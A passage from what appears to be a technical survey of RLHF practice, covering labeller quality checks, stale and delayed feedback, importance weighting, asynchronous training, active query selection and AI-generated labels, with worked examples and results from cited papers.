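When labelling and training run at the same time, a careless answer can affect the policy within minutes. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when their labelling company identified bad labellers too late. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which reduces the effect of occasional slips but doesn't help much against a labeller who consistently misunderstands the task.

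GEAR checked workers' answers within each short session. In a simulated navigation task, Balsells and colleagues gave each crowd worker 12 questions, four of which came from a control task with known answers. They accepted the other eight answers only if the worker had answered every question and made no more than one mistake and one "I don't know" on the controls. They rejected 12 of the 78 workers and kept 445 labels from the rest. Without the check, those 12 workers could have contributed as many as 96 answers, nearly a fifth of the total. Each session took about two minutes, so the check hardly delayed the labels.

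Clear examples help too. For a left-turn driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave crowd workers five worked examples from experts and discarded labels from workers who did badly on a small set of questions with known answers. The remaining labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. Yuan and colleagues collected the labels before training, when they had time to look for common mistakes and rewrite the instructions. A concurrent system could use the same filter if it held back each worker's labels until that worker had answered enough test questions.

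Some bad labels will get through anyway, so the database should record who gave each answer. The team can then delete one person's labels, refit the reward model and rescore the output store. This corrects the reward model, but the policy has already trained on the bad scores, and the team may have to restore a copy of it saved before that training. In GEAR and HuGE, deleting the labels and refitting the distance model is enough, because the robot's attempts in the wrong direction are still valid examples of how to reach the places where it ended up.

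## How late a label can arrive and still help

Each comparison is stored with the two outputs the labeller judged, so a preference for summary A over summary B is still valid if it arrives three days later. By then, though, the policy may have stopped writing anything like either summary, and the label may be of little use.

A live signal, such as pressing a "bad" button while a robot moves or grabbing the wheel of a car, is different because it usually records only the time of the person's reaction. The mistake happened earlier, so if the training program applies the label to whatever the robot or car was doing when the person reacted, it labels the wrong action.

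### Comparisons of outputs the policy no longer produces

Late comparisons do less harm when they are used to train a reward model than when they are used to train the policy directly, as in DPO. Learning is *on-policy* when it uses outputs that the current policy has just produced, and *off-policy* when it uses outputs from any other policy, including an earlier version of the same one.

In an invented example, a policy answers a question with either A or B. An old version wrote A 80% of the time, and people rated 100 of its answers. The current version writes B more often than A.

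| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old policy's answers | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the current policy's answers | 40% | 60% |
| People's average rating | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 3 |

The average rating in the old data is 0.30, but the current policy's answers deserve 0.50. *Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying each rating by

$$w = \frac{\text{probability under the current policy}}{\text{probability under the old policy}}$$

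Each of the 80 ratings of A now counts as half a rating and each of the 20 ratings of B counts as three, which gives $(80 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 3 \times 0.7)/100 = 0.50$.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because 20 ratings now carry 60% of the weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which here is 50, so the 100 old ratings are about as informative as 50 fresh ones. If the old policy had written B only once in 100 answers, that single rating would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be less than 3. If it had never written B, the old ratings couldn't be used to estimate what people think of B, however they were weighted.

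Long answers make this worse because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If the current policy is 2% more likely to choose each word of a 200-word answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 52.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, therefore clips the ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This prevents any single answer from dominating an update, but it also removes much of the correction. In the example, clipping the weights to 0.8 and 1.2 brings the estimate back down to 0.30.

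A team can compute these ratios without further human input, so it can check a late batch of labels before using it. If the ratios are mostly close to 1, the labels still apply to the policy's current behavior. If a few very large ratios dominate, the batch belongs in the reward model's training data and probably shouldn't be used to update the policy directly.

### Asynchronous RL and data one update old

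Most of the evidence on how much delay training can tolerate comes from asynchronous RL. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) reserved one GPU for generating answers while the others trained the policy on the previous batch, so the training data was always one update old.

They first tested how old the data could get. One version of the policy generated $N$ batches of answers, and the policy then took one update on each, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when the policy trained on it. They varied $N$ from 1 to 64 in runs of 256 updates. At $N = 64$, the policy got fresh answers only four times in the run.

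With PPO, results at $N = 2$ were close to those at $N = 1$ and got worse as $N$ increased further. Older data slowed the policy's progress but didn't change the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model. PPO did best with fresh data, but online DPO tolerated old data best. Online DPO samples two answers from a recent policy, has a reward model pick the better one, and applies the DPO update to the pair. It was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Larger policies also handled old data better, but larger reward models made no difference.

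The researchers then ran the asynchronous system on three tasks, using online DPO and data that was one update old. It matched the synchronous version's quality on all three.

| Task | Size of policy | What judged the answers | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 2.8 billion parameters | Reward model trained on a larger model's choices | about 25% |
| General chatbot | 8 billion | Reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices | about 40% |
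| School mathematics | 1 billion | Automatic check of the answer | 68% |

These percentages are on different scales. The chatbot run took 38% less time. The mathematics run went from 218 minutes to 129, which is 68% faster but 41% less time, so the two gains are nearly the same size. In the summarisation test, the asynchronous system also used faster software for writing answers, so overlap accounts for only part of that 25%.

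No person judged an answer during any of these runs. In the mathematics task, a label that took a day to come back would have arrived long after training finished.

Noukhovitch and colleagues mention human labelling as one reason judgements might arrive more slowly than the policy can use them. For such cases, they tried two or three updates on each batch instead of one. The two smaller of their three policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of answers. But all three moved further from the starting model to reach a given win rate, which increases the risk of over-optimisation. A team whose GPUs are idle while it waits for labels faces the same trade-off.

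Other researchers have had less success with old data. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that asynchronous PPO with a staleness of 5 learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy. This fits with PPO's poor tolerance for old data in the earlier tests. The paper's own system instead saves time by having the reward model start reading an answer while the policy is still writing it, and by carrying unusually long answers over to the next update. It reached the same rewards 1.8 to 2.8 times faster than a standard PPO system.

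### A scaling law for staleness

A policy that takes small steps can use older data, because it moves less while the data ages. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Staleness-Learning Rate Scaling Laws for Asynchronous RLHF*, turned this into a rule for the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each step:

$$\eta \ll \min\left\{\frac{R_{\text{batch}}}{S\,G_{\text{upd}}},\ \frac{R_{\text{crit}}}{T\,G_{\text{upd}}}\right\}$$

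Here $S$ is the maximum staleness in updates, $T$ is the length of the run in updates, and $G_{\text{upd}}$ is a limit on the size of an update before the learning rate $\eta$ scales it. Over $S$ updates, the policy can move by at most $S\eta G_{\text{upd}}$, which has to stay well below $R_{\text{batch}}$, the distance at which clipping removes too much of the learning signal from old answers. Over the whole run, the policy can move by at most $T\eta G_{\text{upd}}$, which has to stay well below $R_{\text{crit}}$, the distance from the starting point at which the training objective stops being reliable.

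The derivation covers group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. It assumes that updates are bounded and that a small change in the policy causes only small changes in its answers and the learning signal. Neither distance is known in advance, so a team would have to find its own limits by experiment.

Song and colleagues trained two small Llama models on mathematics problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They refreshed the answer-writing copy of the policy only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows how many updates each run had completed when its reward collapsed to zero. The results were the same for both models.

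| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Staleness ($S$) determined whether a run collapsed, and the learning rate ($\eta$) affected how soon it did. The researchers put the stability limit at $S\eta \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, but the learning rates they tested are too far apart to locate it that precisely. With a refresh every 32 updates, the larger model was also stable at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$, which gives a product of about $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$. A single limit between that and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ would fit every run. The collapse times are also approximate, because the researchers counted them in whole refresh periods.

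Successive updates kept pushing the policy in the same direction in the runs that collapsed, but in stable runs with very low learning rates, the updates soon pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. This explains why some runs stayed stable past the point where the second limit alone predicts collapse.

To apply the rule to human labels, a team has to convert hours of delay into updates. If an update takes one minute, a label that arrives an hour late is 60 updates old, and one that arrives a day late is 1,440 updates old. The largest refresh period that Song and colleagues tested was 32. Keeping $S\eta$ at $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ with a day's delay would require a learning rate of about $10^{-9}$, roughly 90 times lower than the lowest in the table. At that rate, the run would be stable mainly because the policy would hardly be learning. A day's delay would fall within the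 tested range only if each update took at least 45 minutes.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* gives a useful way to see the difference. It defines an answer's staleness as the average age of the policy versions that wrote its words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(j - v_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(c - v_t) + (j - c)$$

Version $v_t$ of the model generated word $t$ of an $n$-word answer, version $c$ was current when the answer was finished, and version $j$ is now being trained on it. Asynchronous systems try to keep the gap $j - c$ to a few updates, but human labelling would add every update made while waiting for the label.

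Newer algorithms are designed to tolerate longer delays. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) builds on a version of PPO that uses one reference policy to correct for old data and another to limit the size of an update. Ordinary PPO uses the old policy for both, so very old data also distorts the limit on update size. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that PPO's clipping restrains only the answers in the batch, which leaves very stale updates weakly controlled, and proposes limits that adapt to the staleness. Both papers address delays between machines rather than delays in human labeling.

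These limits don't apply directly to comparisons used to train a reward model. If the policy trains on its own fresh answers, $S$ stays small even when the labels are days old. But the reward model can still become stale, and a lower learning rate can only delay this problem, not correct it.

### What delayed-feedback theory predicts

Mathematicians have studied late feedback in a simpler setting called a *bandit problem*. A learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options and finds out only how well the chosen option did. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

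Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that delay can add a fixed amount to the regret:

$$\text{regret with delay} \le \text{regret without delay} + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of answers about option $i$ outstanding at any time. Suppose one of two options is worse by 0.1 and can have up to 1,000 answers outstanding. The delay then reduces total reward by at most about 100 units, whether the learner makes ten thousand choices or a million.

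The proof works because an old answer about an option is as useful as a new one. The learner can therefore store answers as they arrive and feed them to an ordinary algorithm as if there had been no delay. This requires a fixed set of options whose results don't change over time, a record of which choice each answer belongs to, and delays that are unrelated to the answers.

RLHF meets only some of these conditions. Each comparison records which outputs were judged, and people's opinions of a given pair probably change little in a week. But the policy keeps producing new outputs, so the set of options isn't fixed. Close comparisons may also take longer to label, in which case the first labels to arrive would over-represent easy comparisons.

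If results can change arbitrarily, the guarantee is much weaker. For that case, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the learner for each outstanding answer, so each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. For a typical algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of choices it makes, 99 outstanding answers would multiply the guaranteed limit on regret by 10. They did not prove that this increase is unavoidable in bandit problems.

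Late feedback can also bias comparisons. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) considers a shopper who is looking at product A when a website suggests product B. Until the shopper switches, the website's data looks like a vote for A, even if the shopper hasn't decided. Suppose 60% of shoppers will eventually choose B, but only half of all decisions arrive within an hour. After an hour, only 30% of shoppers have switched, so most appear to prefer A. Dividing 30% by 0.5, the share of decisions that have arrived, gives the correct figure of 60%.

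Yi and colleagues cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of responses came within an hour and 13% took two weeks or more. A paid labelling project can avoid mistaking a late answer for a refusal by storing unanswered questions as missing, but a product that learns from its users' clicks can't always tell whether a user has declined or just hasn't responded yet.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, extend the theory to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner waits up to $M$ rounds for each answer, which arrives in time with a known probability $\rho$. Answers that do arrive get a weight of $1/\rho$, so if 80% arrive in time, each counts as 1.25 answers. The guaranteed limit on regret is proportional to

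$$\frac{M}{\rho}\, d\sqrt{T}$$

for $T$ rounds and outputs described by $d$ numbers, leaving out logarithmic factors. Doubling the waiting time therefore improves the guarantee only if it more than doubles the share of answers that arrive, though a guarantee of this kind may be far from what happens in practice.

The method beat both ignoring unanswered comparisons and filling them in with the model's guesses. The tests used artificial data and 29 prompt-writing tasks, with simulated delays and no human labellers. If lateness is unrelated to the answer, leaving out unanswered pairs shouldn't bias a reward model, though it leaves fewer labels to learn from.

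### When the signal doesn't say which action it judges

The additive result of Joulani and colleagues depends on timestamps that link each answer to a choice. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) removes that link, so the learner sees only the total reward arriving at each moment. One of its guarantees assumes the learner knows limits on the average delay and on how much the delay varies. The delay of a person supervising a robot is harder to model, because it depends on the person's attention, their trust and how serious the mistake looks.

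*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied this problem in imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's actions instead of maximising a reward. The policy drives a car, and the expert takes over when the policy makes a mistake. If the expert takes over only when the car is about to hit a tree, the policy learns how to avoid the tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the road.

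The researchers measured the loss from late takeovers with a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert so that they could control the delay. With equal amounts of expert data, the policy's reward averaged 4,165 after prompt takeovers, 3,714 after moderately late ones and 3,343 after very late ones. The longest delays reduced the reward by about 20%.

Treating everything in the last few seconds before a takeover as bad also mislabels plenty of good driving when takeovers are late, because the window then has to be long. When the researchers marked all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, the policy did poorly.

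In their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the expert rates how late each takeover was on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means the policy had made only a minor mistake, a 3 means it was about to fail, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the expert couldn't save it. The expert can give these ratings once all the driving is over.

LfDI then turns the takeovers into comparisons. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the expert was at least as quick to intervene during the second stretch. If the expert was less attentive then, the lack of a takeover is weak evidence. A model learns a cost for each action in a given situation, and the Bradley–Terry formula, with total costs in place of scores, gives the probability that one stretch is worse than another.

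Nobody has to say which action caused the takeover. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give a high cost to actions that often precede takeovers. Harmless actions also appear in stretches without a takeover, so they get a lower cost. To keep the costs realistic, the researchers also added random errors to the expert's actions and trained the model to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the error. They then trained the policy to copy the expert where expert actions were available and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere.

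People supervised the three driving tasks. The table compares LfDI with copying the expert's takeovers alone and with a version that learned its costs from ordinary comparisons. That version used at least as many comparisons as there were takeovers.

| Task and measure | Takeovers alone | Ordinary comparisons | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance driven | 510 | 513 | 928 |
| Highway: crashed or left the road | 85% | 83% | 34% |
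| Roundabout: completed | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout: crashed or left the road | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Intersection: completed | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Intersection: crashed or left the road | 45% | 46% | 40% |
| Humanoid: reward | 3,344 | 3,739 | 3,863 |

The highway result is by far the clearest and comes from the most data, more than 2,200 takeovers. On the humanoid task, LfDI's lead over ordinary comparisons is well within the variation between results.

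The experts' ratings helped on the highway task. When the researchers replaced them with the delay they had told the experts to aim for, the distance fell to 706, which was still better than the other methods. Without the random-error step, the distance fell to 381 and nearly every run ended in a crash or off the road.

RLHF can probably use LfDI's method of assigning blame, since LfDI's cost model is close to a reward model with the sign reversed. Someone who stops an AI agent at step 40 of a task may be reacting to a wrong assumption at step 12. A developer could treat the whole stretch before the stop as worse than one that nobody interrupted. The developer could also ask the person afterwards how late they had stepped in, and wouldn't need a quick reply.

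The performance gains are less likely to carry over. LfDI's policy could copy an expert's correct actions, which helped it to act correctly when the learned costs were wrong. A policy that learns only by maximising a reward has no such examples and could exploit errors in the cost model. Zhu and colleagues also trained the cost model after collecting all the takeovers, so their results don't show how well it would work in a run where the policy and the cost model keep changing together.

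## Asking people fewer questions, in fewer rounds

*Active query selection* reduces the number of labels a team has to wait for by asking people only about the outputs whose labels should improve the reward model most. A common method is to train several reward models on different samples of the same labels, have each predict which of two outputs people will prefer, and ask people about the pairs for which the models' predictions differ.

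Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with three reward models. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed labellers the ones with the highest variance among the three predictions. Some invented numbers show what this rule picks out:

| Pair of clips | Model 1: chance that people prefer the first clip | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.002 |
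| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.107 |

A single reward model that predicted 50% for both B and C wouldn't show the difference between them. All three models predict that people will be evenly split on B, so one more answer would change little. The labels so far have led the models to different predictions for C, so any answer will be evidence against at least one of them.

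In some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got better results by picking questions at random than by using the variance rule. They called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer was likely to be, which is much harder to calculate. One plausible reason the rule failed in those tasks is that reward models disagree most about odd clips, so the training data included less of the policy's ordinary behaviour.

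### Mixed results since 2017

How well the method works seems to depend on how it measures uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways of measuring it, each with chosen questions and with random ones. Groups of separately trained reward models predicted preferences significantly better with chosen questions. Dropout, which varies its predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network, did no better with chosen questions. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, did about as well with random questions as with chosen ones.

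The Laplace approximation also passed that test, and it needs only one reward model. It estimates how far the model's parameters could move without fitting the labels much worse, and therefore how much its predictions could change. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applied it to only the last layer of a small language model, about 512 parameters, and updated the reward model after every 200 questions. Another reward model supplied all the labels. With 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on new pairs was 60% with chosen questions and 56% with random ones. With 3,500, it was 64% against 55%, but in a single run. Accuracy with random questions fell slightly even though the number of labels more than doubled, so the results are evidently noisy.

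These tests measured the reward model's predictions. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) evaluated the finished policy and found almost no benefit from choosing the questions. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using AI judges as labellers. Choosing the questions did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model, and it made each cycle of questions and updates take about 20 times as long.

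Their selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. This is very different from choosing pairs on which reward models disagree. A large gap means that the policy already strongly favours one of the two answers, so a comparison that comes out as expected teaches it little. The result is therefore a reason to avoid this rule, but weaker evidence against other rules. The extra computing time would also matter less with human labellers. If a one-minute cycle took 20 times as long, it would last 20 minutes, which is still short compared with a day's wait for labels.

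Choosing questions deliberately did protect one model from damage. On the harmlessness task, when questions were picked at random, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general ability tests with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. Its scores hardly changed with chosen questions. Oh and colleagues found much smaller differences for the stronger models.

### Waiting for one answer before choosing the next question

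Active selection saves the most labels when each question is chosen using the answer to the previous one. But then each question lengthens the run by the full time it takes to get a label.

Suppose readers always prefer the summary closer to some ideal length, which is a whole number of words from 37 to 100. That leaves 64 possibilities. If a labeller compares a 60-word summary with a 77-word one, the choice shows whether the ideal is below or above 68.5 words, which rules out half of them. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, a team can find the ideal length with six questions. If each answer takes a day to come back, the team needs six days.

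The team could instead ask about all 63 possible dividing lines at once and finish in one day. Most of the answers would be redundant, because a reader who wants fewer than 69 words has also answered every question about longer summaries. Between these extremes, $K$ rounds require

$$K\left(64^{1/K} - 1\right)$$

questions in total:

| Rounds | Questions per round | Total questions | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
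| 1 | 63 | 63 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Adding a second round saves 49 questions, but going from three rounds to six saves only three more questions. Each question would need several answers because real labellers make mistakes. Even so, a few rounds could provide most of the saving.

Whether the second round is worth it depends on how many properties the team is learning at once. At $1.75 a label, a rough figure for labellers' pay on long answers, the 49 labels saved for one property would cost $86, while keeping 64 rented GPUs idle for another day costs about $6,900. If the team were learning a thousand such properties at the same time, the second round would save about $86,000 in labels for the same extra day.

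Large batches can also contain redundant questions. If the reward models disagree about one confusing situation, they will probably disagree about every near-copy of it, so the 50 most disputed pairs may amount to a single question. To avoid this, the team has to choose the pairs in a batch together, which it can do before any answers come back.

### REGIME: choose all the questions first

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm called REGIME that needs only one round of labelling. It describes each attempt by a list of numbers, its features. If $x$ is the difference between the features of two attempts, the value of asking about that pair is

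$$\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs already chosen, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable at the start. The value is high when few of the chosen pairs differ in the same way.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and there are three pairs of driving clips. The clips in pairs A and B differ only in speed, by 2.0 and 1.9, and those in pair C differ only in smoothness, by 1.5. Each pair's value starts equal to its difference, so ranking the pairs once and taking the top two would give two questions about speed. REGIME picks A and updates $\Sigma$, without using any labels. The value of B then drops to $1.9/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.85, while C stays at 1.5, so the next question is about smoothness.

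The full algorithm works like this:

1. The agent explores without any reward and learns how its environment responds to its actions.
2. The algorithm chooses $N$ pairs of policies, one pair at a time. Each time it takes the pair with the highest value, based on how the policies are expected to behave.
3. The agent runs every pair of policies and records the attempts.
4. People compare all $N$ pairs, in any order and in parallel.
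5. The algorithm fits a reward to the answers and works out the best policy for that reward.

Zhan and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available policy's, if the number of labels is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $d$ features. This version leaves out logarithmic factors and the effect of how long the attempts are. To halve the permitted error, a team needs four times as many labels. The number of situations the agent can encounter doesn't appear in the formula. An earlier algorithm that alternates between acting and asking needs a number of labels that also grows with the square of the number of situations. In REGIME, the agent deals with those by exploring, which costs machine time but no human time.

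The factor $\kappa$ is less encouraging because it rises exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward. It is the inverse of the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at that difference, about 5 for a difference of 1 and 150 for a difference of 5. Going from 1 to 5 multiplies the guaranteed number of labels by almost 900. When one attempt is far better than another, nearly everybody picks it, so the answers barely show how much better it is. Comparing single actions instead of whole attempts reduces the problem, because one action usually makes a smaller difference, but people then have to judge each action by how well things could go afterwards.

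The guarantee also assumes that the features are known in advance, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The algorithm must search all available policies for the best pair each time, which could be extremely slow. The paper's case is mathematical, with no experiments in its main text.

REGIME avoids the usual risk of offline collection by trying out very different policies beforehand, so that the comparisons cover the behaviour of good policies as well as bad ones. This might be feasible for a small robot task, but a language model can write far too many kinds of answer to try them all first, and nobody has a complete list of the features that make an answer good.

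Part of the idea still carries over to language models. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculate nearly the same value, using features taken from the model's internal activations. During training, they give a bonus to answers that differ from the answer they are compared with in ways few earlier comparisons covered, and they report consistent improvements over other exploration methods. Their policy learns from the labels after every round, so it still has to wait for them. But the record of what the comparisons have covered depends only on the questions, so a team could update it as soon as a question is sent.

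### "Efficient Exploration at Scale"

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* instead updates everything after each small batch. For every prompt, the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks on top, which add well under 5% to its size, and each makes its own prediction. The system then asks for a label on the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance.

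In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

After every 64 labels, the system updates the reward model, the extra networks and the policy. The policy learns from the answers shown to people and from other answers that the reward model scores especially high or low, including answers to another 64 prompts that nobody labels. The system writes 2,048 answers for every 64 labels. The small positive amount added to every learning signal keeps the policy from collapsing under such frequent updates.

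This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier research reported gains of two to five times. Extrapolating from fitted curves, they also project that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so the projection extends to five times the data for the new method and 5,000 times the data for the offline one.

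The method did much better here than chosen questions did in Oh and colleagues' tests, possibly because it measures disagreement directly and has a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried leaving out the reward model and couldn't get competitive results.

All the labels in these experiments came from a reward model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, instead of people. The same model also judged the results. It made each choice at random, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The learning system assumes that choices follow this formula, but real labellers follow it less closely.

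The experiments didn't model label latency either. The thousand overnight labellers imagined earlier, who together return 10,000 answers a day, would take about 315 days to provide 20,000 labels in rounds of 64, but only 21 days to provide the 200,000 offline labels. The method that uses a tenth of the labels is faster only if each round's answers come back within about 83 minutes.

For long answers, offline collection would cost $350,000, compared with $35,000. Asking 1,000 questions per round would be a compromise, taking 22 days and still needing only 20,000 labels if the method remained as efficient. The paper compares updates after every 64 choices with updates after every 25,600 and tests nothing in between, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold gain would remain. Testing intermediate round sizes may be the most useful next experiment for a team with human labellers.

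### Letting a model answer

A language model can compare two answers in seconds at any time of day. Researchers call the result *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. The main direct comparison with human labels is from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave Google's PaLM 2 a prompt and two answers, asked it to reason about their quality, and recorded how likely it was to reply "1" or "2". They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then trained a policy against each. People judged the policies:

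| What people judged | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

People liked the two policies' summaries equally in side-by-side comparisons. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which accounts for part of their success. Correcting for length lowers their win rates to 61% and 59%.

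Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label cost 67 cents at 2023 prices. The AI figure is for GPT-4 and includes asking about every pair twice. The human figure comes from a commercial service's price list and doesn't include the cost of training the labellers.

They also tried leaving out the reward model and having the language model score every answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained in the usual way with an AI labeller of the same size. This method has no reward model that can become outdated and no labelling stage to wait for.

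### When a model makes the same mistake every time

The usual objection to AI labels is that a model's errors can be systematic, and an agreement rate doesn't show whether they are. In the summarisation test, PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78% of comparisons, counting only those where the human labeller had been confident. That rate looks good, since people agree with each other about 73–77% of the time.

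Suppose two labellers are both wrong 22% of the time. One makes mistakes at random on every kind of question. Most of that labeller's labels for each kind are still right, so a reward model trained on enough of them learns the correct order. The other labeller wrongly picks the long, vague answer whenever there is one, which happens in 22% of the pairs, and is right on the rest. More labels from this labeller only reinforce the reward model's error. The policy then learns to write long, vague answers, which soon make up far more than 22% of its output.

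One well-documented error of this type is favouring an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, usually choosing the second. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers cancels this bias. A bias towards a certain style or opinion has no equally simple fix, because it stays the same whichever answer comes first. Lee and colleagues warn that trained policies could amplify such biases, and they recommend carefully trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law.

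Human labels can have systematic errors too. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers rewarded copied summaries until the policies did little but copy. However, people's blind spots tend to differ, whereas a million labels from one model all share the same ones.

Mixing human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, and the resulting policy did no better than one trained on human labels alone. They suggest training with AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's outputs, which would also let people start labelling later in training.

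### Sending only the hard comparisons to people

It makes more sense to ask people about problems the model is likely to get wrong. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tried this with mathematics and physics problems. The model solves each problem several times, and the system pairs a solution that has the most common answer, which it treats as better, with one that has the rarest answer, which it treats as worse. If even the most common answer is rare, the pair becomes a candidate for checking by an "oracle", which in this design means human assessment.

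This rule alone would miss the worst errors, which the model makes every time. The system therefore also looks for problems on which the model is consistent but whose internal representations are far from those of any problem the oracle has confirmed the model solved correctly. It sends the most unusual of these to the oracle too, and keeps the model's own labels for the remaining consistent pairs.

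After four rounds, CoAct had raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points on school mathematics, 8 on competition mathematics and 13 on physics. It beat the best method that used only oracle labels by 4 to 8 points. With one of the starting models, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24% to 35% with random questions, 39% with the best rule for choosing questions, and 44% with CoAct. But after the first round on competition mathematics, CoAct scored 8% and random selection 11%, so the model's own labels may be a poor substitute for oracle labels early on.

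Xu and colleagues also proved when AI labels should help. With $N_o$ correct oracle labels and $N_a$ AI labels of which a share $e$ are wrong, adding the AI labels reduces the policy's shortfall from the ideal by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_a (1-2e)^2}{N_o}}$$

If 20% of the AI labels are wrong, an AI label is worth 0.36 of an oracle label. Adding 9,000 AI labels to 1,000 oracle labels roughly halves the shortfall. But the proof assumes that every AI label is equally likely to be wrong, as with the labeller who makes mistakes at random, so it doesn't cover the labeller who always prefers vague answers.

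Mathematics also suits this method because a problem has one correct answer, and a model is less likely to repeat the same wrong answer than the right one. When a question asks for an opinion, getting the same answer from a model eight times doesn't make that answer any better.

A team that sends people only the hard comparisons should therefore also send them a random sample of those the model labels alone. With 400 of these, the team can estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, how often people agree with the model. It should also check the disagreements for a common cause, because a 20% error rate does much less harm when the errors are scattered than when they all favour the same kind of answer.

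### Going back to the experts during training

Some outputs need an expert to read them slowly and explain what is wrong. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to spread a small amount of such feedback over a long training run. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A copy of the model being trained served as a *proxy* and scored most outputs, while the "expert" gave the rest a score and a detailed critique.

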